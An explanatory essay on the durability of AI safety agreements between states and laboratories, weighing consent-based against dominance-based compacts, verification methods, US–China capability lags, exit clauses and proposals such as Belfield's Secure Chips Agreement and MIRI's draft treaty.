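# How long shared AI safety agreements last when one party leads in capability and controls verification

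## What these agreements are and what can make them fail

In an AI safety agreement, states, or the companies that build advanced AI systems, promise one another to address the dangers of those systems. They may agree to test models together, warn each other when something goes wrong, or refrain from certain kinds of development. The word "compact" covers all of these agreements, whether or not they are legally binding.

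In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, Chesterman (2026) describes the international response so far as fragmented and overwhelmingly non-binding. He cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven states, the wealthy members of the G7, had joined all seven of the most important initiatives, while a hundred others had joined none. Without a court or police force behind it, an agreement survives only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that every party continues to prefer keeping it, or if one party is strong enough to make the others comply. Durability means how long members both stay in an agreement and comply with it, especially after power or interests shift.

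One general question in political theory is whether agreements last longer when their members choose them or when a strong party imposes them. AI complicates this question because the strong party may also be the only one able to see who is cheating.

### Testing, warning and holding back

Shared testing is the easiest kind of compact to find. In July 2026 the two governments' testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. In a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The testers ran the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which presumably required the developers'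 cooperation. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a broader promise among laboratories, in which six American technology companies voluntarily accepted outside auditors.

Incident sharing means telling the other parties about accidents, thefts and attacks that involve AI. The current example between states is the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The example among laboratories is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which large developers exchange information about threats. The case for sharing is clearest when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online by itself, breaks into another country's systems without orders, and that country's government has to decide whether it is under attack.

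Agreements that limit development are the most demanding for their members, and there are few firm examples. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on such guardrails in Shenzhen on 19 November, but does not describe them. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but mentions no limit on what either may build. Until someone publishes a text, it seems safest to treat the guardrails as a statement of intent. Laboratories are at a similar stage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that developers slow the rate at which they advance the most capable systems.

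The three kinds of agreement differ in how much a laboratory loses by complying. It loses little by letting outsiders test a finished model. If it reports its accidents, it risks embarrassment and perhaps some secrets. If it stops training, it may lose its position altogether, so the temptation to cheat should be strongest under limits on development. A good record in shared testing is therefore weak evidence that a limit on development would hold.

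### Consent, imposition and dominance

A compact is consent-based if each party prefers joining to staying out, and nobody has threatened it or taken away what it already had. It is imposed if weaker parties accept it because a stronger one punishes refusal or makes the status quo unavailable. Suppose a state that controls the supply of advanced chips offers a weaker state more of them in return for joining. The weaker state can refuse and be no worse off, so if it joins, it does so by consent. If the stronger state instead cuts off the chips that the weaker one already buys, then restores them only to members, the compact is imposed, although the final bargain (chips for membership) looks much the same on paper. Real cases tend to fall between these extremes, partly because the two sides will disagree about what the status quo was.

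A party can dominate in capability, meaning that its models can do more than anyone else's, or in inputs, such as chips and the factories that make them. A dominant party is a state or laboratory with a clear lead in either or both. Where only two parties matter, the more capable is the leader and the other is the follower. A party can separately dominate in verification. A sole verifier is the only party that can check whether any party, including itself, is complying.

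One party may not hold all of these at once. Chesterman points out that states have formidable power over markets, infrastructure and strategic inputs, while a small number of private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. A government could therefore control the supply of chips without having its own frontier model, and a laboratory could lead in capability without being able to inspect a rival's data centre.

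### Why restraint is hard to keep

Suppose two parties agree to stop training models above a certain size. Each does better if both stop than if both race, because a race leaves neither of them time to make its systems safe. But each does best if it secretly continues while the other stops, and worst if it stops alone. Cheating therefore looks like the better choice whatever the other party does, and if both reason this way, they end up in the race they wanted to avoid. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Secretly moving ahead while the others keep to the agreement is usually called breakout.

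The dilemma assumes that a successful cheater would benefit. A government that thought it might lose control of an unsafe system would have less reason to build one in secret, and would mainly worry about whether the other side saw the same danger. How much of the problem is temptation to cheat and how much is mistrust depends on what each party believes about the technology, and their beliefs may differ.

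In an essay that Qian quotes at length in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down unilaterally only by as much as their companies lead those of authoritarian states. Beyond that point, he argues, Chinese projects would pull ahead. Qian, a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before the United States could accept a slowdown. Nobody gave her a clear figure. She infers from American policy that the working answer is "the larger, the better", and she fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against any restraint. If she is right, a growing lead may not make the leader more willing to sign an agreement.

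A compact that is to survive these incentives needs four things: willing entry, detection, time to respond and a response worth making.

Parties enter an agreement willingly only if each expects to do better inside it than outside. When a stronger party imposes an agreement, it meets this condition by making it worse to stay out, so the others enter willingly only in a limited sense. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a survey of technical options by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), argues that nations may be much more likely to agree on rules that they can reliably verify. It also warns that governments may see some methods, especially on-site inspections, as an intrusion on privacy and sovereignty. Stricter verification can therefore make an agreement more attractive to the party that wants assurance and less attractive to the party that would be inspected.

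Detection, on their account, should be early and reliable. Early means before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage, and reliable means that a violation would very probably come to light. They consider two violations: a training run that breaks the agreed rules, for example by using more computation than the compact allows, and a data centre that the compact forbids. Against these they set ten methods, which fall into groups according to whose permission a verifier needs:

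- National technical means, a state's own intelligence tools, need nobody's permission. They include satellite and infrared images, estimates of electricity use, customs and financial records, and reports from insiders.
- Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers need the consent of the state under suspicion.
- Chips that report their own location or use need rules that bring in the hardware manufacturers.

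These groups of methods differ in how much they favour a dominant party. States with many satellites and large intelligence services get the most from national technical means, and a state with authority over the chip makers would have a head start with reporting chips, so a lead in inputs could turn into a lead in verification. A weaker party could most easily share in inspections, if the stronger one let inspectors in. No method is foolproof. A cheater could put a data centre underground, pump its heat into a large body of water, or spread the work over several small sites. Wasil and colleagues expect better results from combining several methods, so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others.

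The response window is the time the other parties have to answer a breakout before it becomes decisive. Its length depends on how soon they notice, how quickly AI advances, and how far the cheater is from a decisive advantage. An agreement with excellent detection can still fail if the others discover the violation only a week before the breakout becomes decisive.

A response to cheating is worth making if the cheater loses more from it than it gained by cheating, and the responder loses little enough that it will carry the response out. Researchers have studied responses much less than detection, and Wasil and colleagues leave the choice of proportionate responses to later research. This gap is worse when power is unequal, because a dominant party can punish a follower, for instance by withholding chips, but a follower may have no comparable way to punish the dominant party. The follower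 can instead look for credible restraint, which is a promise by the dominant party not to exploit its advantage, backed by something that makes the promise believable.

### Testing a model and checking a promise

Testing a model and verifying compliance require different tools, though public discussion often confuses them. Testing shows what a model can do, or how it behaves, when given tasks, while verification shows whether a party is keeping its commitments. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 found that the model completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and that it never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, on a separate set of 41 software vulnerabilities. The assessment could not show whether Moonshot AI was training a stronger model at the same time, or on whose chips.

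Testing models and verifying limits also involve different assumptions about the party being examined. A tester usually works with a model that its developer has released or handed over, whereas Wasil and colleagues assume from the start that someone is trying to hide a data centre or a training run. Shared testing can support a compact on limits, for example by showing which capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict. But a government that cannot see anyone's data centres cannot verify a limit on training, even if it can test every public model.

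### How far ahead anyone is

Analysts usually express a capability lead in months, as the time since the frontier was where the follower is now. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was eight points on the index, similar to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its GPT-5.5. This figure compares two ways of releasing a model, though commentators often read it as the American lead over China because Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. Some Chinese models are closed, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is available only through the company's own interface, and OpenAI and Google have both released open weights. Comparing the two countries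 directly, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

Cyber capability may matter more for a safety compact than general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the closed frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks. The seven-month estimate comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI declines to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. By 16 October, Epoch AI's overview page *Open-weight models* gave a cyber lag of six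 to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. The two organisations use different tests, so this is only slight evidence that the gap has begun to widen again.

The newest estimates of the general gap between American and Chinese models come from secondary accounts. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that a gap of three to six months could grow to nine if American companies block distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

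Some measures make the lead look negligible. Business Today (2026) reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index calls the performance gap "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7 percent in March. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3 percent in October. Such small percentages can still correspond to a lag of several months. Epoch AI's eight-point gap is only about 5 percent of GPT-5.5's score of 158, but it amounts to four months of progress.

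Estimates of the lead also depend on who measures it. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, while DeepSeek's own reported results implied about two. There are good reasons to give CAISI's figure more weight, since it used some private benchmarks and committed to its list before seeing any results. But CAISI is an agency of the leading state, so a Chinese negotiator might weigh the evidence differently. A fair summary of the American lead in released models is half a year, give or take a few months.

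The published lags cover only released models. CAISI compared publicly released models, and Epoch AI's table lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system without a score. A laboratory may be well ahead of its own public products, and outsiders cannot tell by how much. Parties to an agreement meant to prevent secret advances need to know that gap more than almost anything else.

The lags also leave out computing power, where the United States is much further ahead. 80,000 Hours estimates that it has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and Qian thinks Chinese developers are limited more by access to advanced chips and memory than by talent, data or electricity. Help from abroad may partly explain why the American lead in capability is nevertheless only half a year. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese laboratories have rented American chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia. Many observers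 also believe that Chinese laboratories have distilled American models, though several of the laboratories deny it.

The US can block some of that help and has started to do so. On 16 November 2026, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) say the new restrictions are among the things that could test the détente between the two countries.

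## The view that agreements last when their members consent

Many political scientists and lawyers think an agreement that its members chose is easier to run than one that a strong party forced on them, and more likely to survive when that party weakens. They would advise a government to seek a rival's consent even if it could cut off the rival's chips. Most of them wrote about treaties on trade, arms or the environment, but researchers have recently made similar arguments about AI.

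### How orders arise and what wears them down

In *Regime dynamics*, Young (1982) sorted international regimes, the rules and habits that govern some area of relations between states, by how they arise. A spontaneous order grows out of many separate decisions without anyone designing it, as would happen if laboratories all began to publish safety tests because their rivals did. In a negotiated order, members agree to the terms. In an imposed order, a dominant actor gets others to conform. Negotiated and imposed orders correspond roughly to consent-based and imposed compacts.

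Young also names three pressures that change a regime: contradictions within it, shifts in the structure of power, and outside forces. Any of these can damage any kind of order, and technical progress is an unusually strong outside force in AI. But a shift in power should do the most harm to an imposed order, because its other members conform only while the dominant actor is strong enough to make them. Young similarly suggested that many of America's international problems in his own time stemmed from the erosion of its dominance.

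### Why a strong state might limit its own power

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, asks how the winners of major wars have turned a temporary advantage into a lasting order. A winner can dominate the other states, abandon them, or build institutions they will want to stay in. The third option is hard because weaker states fear the first two. They may also expect the winner to decline, in which case they would do better to bargain later.

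In Ikenberry's solution, the leading state accepts rules that restrict how it uses its strength and gives up some immediate gains. In return, the weaker states commit to an order that suits the leader and stay committed after its advantage shrinks. He compares the result to a constitution, which serves to "limit the returns to power". Under a constitution, the loser of an election accepts defeat because the winner cannot use one victory to rule forever.

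His main example is the set of institutions that the United States helped to create between 1944 and 1951, including the United Nations and NATO. Many theorists expected NATO to weaken once the Soviet threat had gone, but it did not. Its survival is good evidence that an institution can outlive its original purpose, but weaker evidence that one can outlive its leader's power, because the end of the Cold War left the United States further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state in three centuries. The order was also not wholly consensual at the start, since the victors occupied Germany and Japan before those countries became members in good standing.

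Ikenberry argues that democracies are better at binding themselves than other states, so his theory offers more support for an AI agreement between the United States and its allies than for one with China. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that interlocking institutions limit what a dominant state can do. Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to lock others in while leaving itself as free as possible. These doubts matter because the exchange works only if the leader can offer credible restraint.

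Hegemonic stability theory holds that strong regimes depend on one dominant state and collapse as power disperses. In *The demand for international regimes* (1982), Robert Keohane objected that the theory does not explain why regimes change more slowly than the distribution of power. His book *After Hegemony* (1984) explains this lag by the services that institutions provide to their members. As Ikenberry summarises the argument, institutions reduce uncertainty, make bargains easier to reach, and give states information that helps them achieve joint gains. Members still want these services after the founder has weakened, and keeping an institution is usually easier than building a new one.

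An AI incident channel fits this explanation well. Once two governments have agreed whom to call and what counts as an incident, both would lose something by closing the channel, regardless of which had the better models. A limit on training fits less easily because the temptation to cheat is stronger.

### Why governments tend to keep their promises

In *On Compliance*, the lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) assume that states generally tend to comply with their agreements. They admit that nobody can verify this, and ask how one should weigh Iraq's consistent respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They consider the opposite claim, that states break agreements whenever doing so benefits them, equally untestable. Their article therefore gives reasons to expect compliance but does not measure it.

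Agreements last partly because of how governments work. Reconsidering a treaty takes officials' time, so they usually follow the existing rule until circumstances have clearly changed. Ministries build the rule into their routines, and an official who proposes to break it has to persuade colleagues who already apply it.

Other reasons for this view concern how treaties are made. International law binds a state only with its own consent, so a government need not accept terms that conflict with its interests. Negotiation may also change how a government sees those interests. American positions on arms control emerge from bargaining among the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the CIA and several other bodies. By the time a president signs a treaty, most of the people who could obstruct it have had a say in it. Even the victors in a war seem to want the loser's consent.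 After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council insisted that Iraq accept the ceasefire terms, though Iraq was hardly free to refuse.

These habits may be weaker in AI. Routines take time to form, and the Chinese-American channel is only a few months old. A laboratory's chief executive can probably also reverse a promise with much less internal argument than a government can.

### How consent could make a compact last

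These writers suggest that consent helps agreements last in three steps. First, a party that is free to refuse will object to terms it expects to break, and the others can change those terms before anyone relies on them. If the terms are imposed, the same party has a reason to sign and then evade them. Freedom to refuse does not expose a party that intends to cheat from the start, since that party will sign anything.

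An agreement is easier to enforce when most members prefer to comply, because they can reserve sanctions for the rare member that does not. Chayes and Chayes describe sanctions as costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect, which is why states seldom use them.

A compact that its members consent to can survive a fall in the leader's power. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose membership of an imposed compact is worth 5 to a follower and leaving is worth 8. If the leader can inflict a penalty of 4 for leaving, the follower stays, because leaving is then worth only 4. If the leader weakens and can inflict only 2, leaving is worth 6 and the follower goes. But if the leader had offered terms worth 9 from the start, the follower would stay without any penalty, however weak the leader became.

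But a large enough change of interests can still break the agreement. If a technical advance raised the value of leaving from 8 to 12, the follower would want to leave on either set of terms. The leader would need a penalty of more than 3 to keep it in the consent-based agreement, and more than 7 to keep it in the imposed one. Consent therefore reduces the penalty the leader needs, but the leader has to accept worse terms for itself.

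### A race that both sides would rather avoid

How attractive a breakthrough would make leaving an agreement depends on how the parties expect the race to end. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) consider a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing make, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act rationally to survive. They argue that these same assumptions imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

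A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the data centres before the project was complete. Capabilities would have to advance very fast to produce such an advantage, leaving little time to learn how to control the system. The few people who did control it would hold overwhelming power inside their own country, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race. If all this is right, each side should prefer mutual restraint even to racing alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma.

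Katzke and Futerman illustrate the point with a table of payoffs. It describes a trust dilemma if each pair of numbers gives the column player's payoff first, and on that reading one side's results are:

| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With these payoffs, the agreement would hold even if verification left a great deal of doubt. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and that little enforcement would be needed.

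The conclusion depends on how bad each side thinks a race would be. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each side would need to be more than 50 percent confident in the other. If it were worth less than 2, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would help. The table also gives both sides the same payoffs, so it doesn't represent the reasoning of a party with a large lead, which may think it can win quickly and safely.

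Another of their examples shows how a government that fears AI might still race. It believes that its own project has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, but that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that its rival will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as a catastrophe. So it builds. If verification could lower the chance of the rival going ahead to below 10 percent, the government would stop. The example is useful because it shows concretely what verification contributes, and because the government never wants to cheat.

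It is unclear how many governments would regard winning the AI race as a disaster. The people Qian interviewed in Washington seemed to want the largest possible lead, which suggests that they did not. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that political will is a more important barrier than verification technology. They are optimistic only about controls on superintelligence, and expect controls on AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart.

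### When a way out helps

A party that consents today may not consent in five years, and if it foresees this, it may refuse to join an agreement it cannot leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines how an agreement might end, using a hypothetical one in which China and the members of NATO cap the computing power that a developer may use to train a model. No party can switch off another's data centres, so a state's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation.

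An exit clause can make such an agreement last longer by bringing in parties that would reject a permanent commitment. It also gives an unhappy member an alternative to cheating. If that member gives notice, the others have time to react, whereas a secret breakout would leave them less time. Finke argues that members are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, especially in a field where governments may quickly change their minds about the risks and benefits.

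He recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the cap. If the parties could not agree on these, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Any member could withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

The four-month notice period is based on an estimate of how fast an outsider could catch up. Finke imagines a state outside the agreement that obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building the facilities. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free of the agreement by then to stay ahead. This notice period is short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that an earlier study analysed.

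A short notice period protects the member that leaves, but the members that stay would usually want a longer one. The clause may also favour the leader, even though it gives every member the same right to leave. Finke assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If that gap persisted under the cap and the United States gave notice, China would have four months to close a seven-month gap. If China gave notice, the United States would have four months' warning on top of its existing lead.

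An exit clause shortens an agreement's life when leaving is so easy that members stop planning around it for the long term. A fixed end date has a similar effect, because developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last year preparing to expand, and opponents of renewal know when to lobby. Finke would therefore omit the right to withdraw if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He points to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which no party could begin to leave for about 14 years, and to controversial withdrawals from other treaties. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and many states still do not recognise North Korea's 2003 withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

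Even if a treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state can sometimes withdraw under the law of treaties after a fundamental change of circumstances that nobody foresaw. Finke thinks a sudden advance by an outsider might qualify.

The right to leave an agreement does not always prevent cheating. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention can leave on three months' notice. None ever has, but Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated the treaty. A secret violator continues to benefit from the others' restraint, and it would lose that benefit by leaving openly. A party is therefore likely to leave rather than cheat only if it expects the others to discover the cheating.

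### Whether members comply only because the terms are easy

An agreement can fail even when its parties comply with it. Chayes and Chayes mention that the parties to the International Whaling Convention kept fully to their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this into a general objection. They judged the depth of an agreement by how far it moves states from what they would have done without it. Members of a deep agreement usually have more to gain by cheating while the others comply, so deterring them takes heavier punishment. If states keep most of their treaties with hardly any enforcement, that may be because most treaties require very little.

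The most serious problem for the consent view lies in the screening that is supposed to make consent work. Parties that can refuse any term will tend to refuse the most demanding ones. The United States and China might faithfully exchange accident reports for 20 years while both build whatever they like. Their agreement would last, but the need for consent would have removed its most important terms.

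The three also suspected that enforcement played a larger part in well-known cases of voluntary restraint than it seemed to. According to the political scientist Xinyuan Dai, they found that fear of punishment for a dramatic violation helped secure compliance with some American-Soviet arms control agreements, although the treaties had no formal enforcement provisions.

Defenders of consent can reply that deep agreements do not always tempt their members to cheat. In the trust dilemma, a ban on superintelligence would be a very deep agreement, but neither side would want to break it while the other complied. This holds if leaders share the beliefs behind the payoffs. It does not apply to agreements on useful and less frightening systems, where cheating would bring ordinary commercial and military gains.

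They can also point out that shallow agreements sometimes lead to deeper ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its members to study the ozone layer but set no binding cuts in emissions, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Finke borrows this two-stage design for AI. But he thinks AI moves too fast for a first stage without limits, so he would impose the cap immediately and leave only the conditions for relaxing it until later. That makes the first stage deep, so the objection applies to it too.

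A compact can rest on consent and still have penalties. A government may agree in advance to sanctions it would hate to suffer, because the same sanctions would restrain the other members. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom give strong reasons to doubt that deep agreements can work without punishment, but their argument counts mainly against Chayes and Chayes, who put little weight on punishment. It counts less against Ikenberry, because the exchange he describes could include penalties.

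The penalties would also have to work against the strongest member, and it is not obvious which ones would. In Finke's scenario, the great powers risk little except their reputations. He notes that a good reputation is especially valuable if states with advanced AI would still gain from trading with states that lack it, but he is unsure they would.

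## The view that a dominant party holds an agreement together

Punishing a member that cheats on an agreement is expensive and loses goodwill, so each member would rather leave it to someone else. Many theorists of power think this is why agreements among equals tend to fail. They think an agreement lasts when one party gains so much from it that it will pay for inspections, reward those who join and punish those who cheat, even if nobody helps.

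### Why one state might pay for everyone

The economist Charles Kindleberger used this argument to explain the Great Depression in *The World in Depression* (1973). He argued that the slump was so deep and long because no country stabilized the world economy by keeping its markets open to others' unsold goods, continuing to lend abroad in bad times and supplying cash in a panic. Britain was no longer able to do this, and the United States was unwilling to.

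In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin described a harsher leader than Kindleberger's benefactor, one that writes rules to suit itself and makes other states follow them. The order is stable as long as no other state expects to gain by overturning it. But the leader's costs tend to rise while its technology spreads to its rivals, and Gilpin thought such shifts in power had usually ended in a major war.

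A small calculation shows why the leader's size matters. Suppose a safety regime costs 6 a year to run and yields benefits worth 20, which ten states share whether or not they pay.

| Who pays | Their share of the benefits | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal states | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| A leader with half the benefits | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| The same leader after its share has halved | 5 | 6 | −1 |
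| The weakened leader and a second state | 5 + 4 | 6 | 3 |

When the ten states are equals, none will pay for the regime alone. Four of them could split the cost and each come out 0.5 ahead, but there are 210 possible groups of four, and every state would rather be outside the group that pays. A leader that gets 10 from the regime will pay the whole cost, even if the other nine states contribute nothing. If its benefit falls to 5, it stops paying, and all ten states lose a regime whose total benefits are more than three times its cost.

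The last row of the table illustrates an objection that Duncan Snidal made in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985). The second state has no reason to contribute while the leader provides everything, but it does once the leader is about to stop. Neither will contribute alone, but together they get a benefit of 9 for a contribution of 6. Snidal concluded that a small group could replace the hegemon, so a leader's decline need not end cooperation and might spread the burden more fairly.

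The two states would still have to divide the bill. The leader would pay up to 5 and the second state up to 4, so the leader's share could be anything from 2 to 5, and they might quarrel over it. Each would also need to believe that the other would keep paying. A regime that continued in this way after its hegemon lost dominance would depend on the consent of two states, even if the other eight had no say.

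A weakened leader could instead keep the regime going by collecting 0.2 from each of the other nine states, all of which would still gain on average. But a leader with the power to do that might collect 2 from each, which is more than the average follower gains from the regime (about 1.7). Snidal pointed out that a coercive leader's order need not benefit everyone in it. The stability of an order is therefore poor evidence that its members are better off.

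### What followers get for obeying

In *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009), David Lake explains why weaker states often obey a dominant one. He treats the relationship as an exchange in which the dominant state supplies order, for example by protecting its followers from attack, and they accept its authority over some of their affairs. Followers would presumably resist if they expected to give up more than that order was worth to them. Lake found that states more subordinate to the United States spent less on their own defence and were more likely to join the wars it led.

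In Lake's account, people in the follower states build their businesses and careers around the order and would lose a great deal if it ended. A country whose banks and hospitals ran on American models and chips might keep to American safety rules for the same reason. Lake's dominant state must be willing to punish disobedience, but it also needs some of the restraint that Ikenberry recommends, because followers it exploits will stop seeing its authority as legitimate.

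### Joining an agreement one would rather not have

In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber writes about states that join agreements they wish nobody had made. Strong states have what he calls "go-it-alone power" if they can gain by cooperating with each other and their cooperation takes away the situation that others preferred. One of his examples is the North American Free Trade Agreement. Once the United States and Canada had their own free trade agreement, Mexico risked losing trade and investment to Canada. On Gruber's account, Mexico would have preferred that nobody have such an agreement, but that was no longer possible.

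Suppose a weak state gets a payoff of 5 from the original situation. Two strong states then make a deal that leaves it with 2 if it stays out and 3 if it joins. It joins, and ends up worse off than before. This is an imposed compact as defined earlier, because the weak state can no longer choose the original situation. But the strong states made no threat, and may not have considered the weak state. Its government would truthfully say that it doesn't want to leave, because leaving would reduce its payoff from 3 to 2.

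Whether this counts as imposition depends on what the weak state was entitled to, and the two sides may disagree about that. Outsiders would have to ask whether the weak state would prefer that the agreement had never existed, since the fact that it signed and stays does not settle the matter.

The pressure Gruber describes, in which two states go ahead with a deal whether or not a weaker state joins, should last longer than an ordinary threat. A leader that threatens to punish refusal has to use its own resources to do so, and may back down. Two states that benefit from their own deal have no such reason to stop, so the weak state can't hope they are bluffing. But the weak state stays only because it does better inside the agreement than outside it. If someone offers it more to stay out, it will leave.

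### American leadership in AI

Several proposals for AI depend on a dominant party, which in most of them is the United States. The fullest is *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), which proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that had not met international safety standards. A new agency would set the standards and monitor compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

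Belfield expects many states to join because they share a fear of unsafe AI. He adds that once the agreement existed, even states that had not initially agreed with it would have a reason to take part, because they would want to keep their access to chips. This is very close to Gruber's mechanism, except that a state could regain access by meeting the standards. Belfield points out that American export controls already cut some countries off without offering them a way to regain access.

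He also proposes that the United States and its allies train the largest models together, in partnership with private companies. The partnership would follow the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies contributed money and got limited access. The American government would make the main decisions, and the allies would expect it to notify or consult them. In Lake's terms, the allies would trade obedience for access to the technology and a share of its benefits.

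The allies would have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes essential machines for chip factories, Taiwan produces the most advanced chips, and Canada and France have plenty of electricity. Belfield suggests the allies could threaten to build a rival project if the United States shut them out, but he doubts the threat would be very credible, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

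Belfield's joint project would exclude China, mainly because of the risk of espionage. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from the research organisation Forethought, finds such a project more feasible than one led by the United Nations, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China, whose exclusion could lead to racing or conflict. Belfield replies that a joint project would frighten rivals less than a purely American one, because no single leader could easily persuade allies and companies to join a surprise attack.

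A related proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), takes its name from Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. O'Keefe would have the United States and its allies regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits with other countries, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. Sharing the benefits matters for how long the agreement lasts, because a follower that gets useful AI from it would lose something by leaving. The leader therefore does not have to rely only on withholding technology.

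In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, applied the argument to talks with China. It advises the US government to extend the American lead, because that would provide more time to manage the risks of AI that automates AI research and more leverage in negotiations about them. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China, which gives it a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could raise the ratio to well over 100 but would add only several months to the lead, so capability seems to respond rather weakly to computing power. Stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models might add another seven months, according to an industry estimate that IFP cites. In the best case, the lead could exceed two years.

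It is less clear how a longer lead would turn into leverage. A chip restriction helps a negotiator if the other side believes it can get the restriction lifted by making concessions. But lifting it would shorten the lead that IFP wants to extend. IFP also wants Congress to write some restrictions into law, which would make them harder for a president to trade away. The lead might still help in the way Gruber describes, by showing China that the United States could manage without an agreement. For that to work, China would have to believe that an agreement was better for it than continuing to trail.

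### A pact between two leaders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, proposes an agreement that relies on both consent and dominance. In November 2025, its governance team published a complete draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would agree to stop advancing AI, then bring everyone else into the agreement or hold them back.

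They want two leaders because one would not be enough. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped together but left others free to continue, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

The draft measures training in floating-point operations, the individual steps of arithmetic that a chip performs. It measures clusters of chips by comparison with the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. The conference version that Scher and colleagues published in 2026 keeps the main limits, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the full set:

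- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- A training run of more than 10²² operations needs approval and monitoring.
- Owners must move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility.

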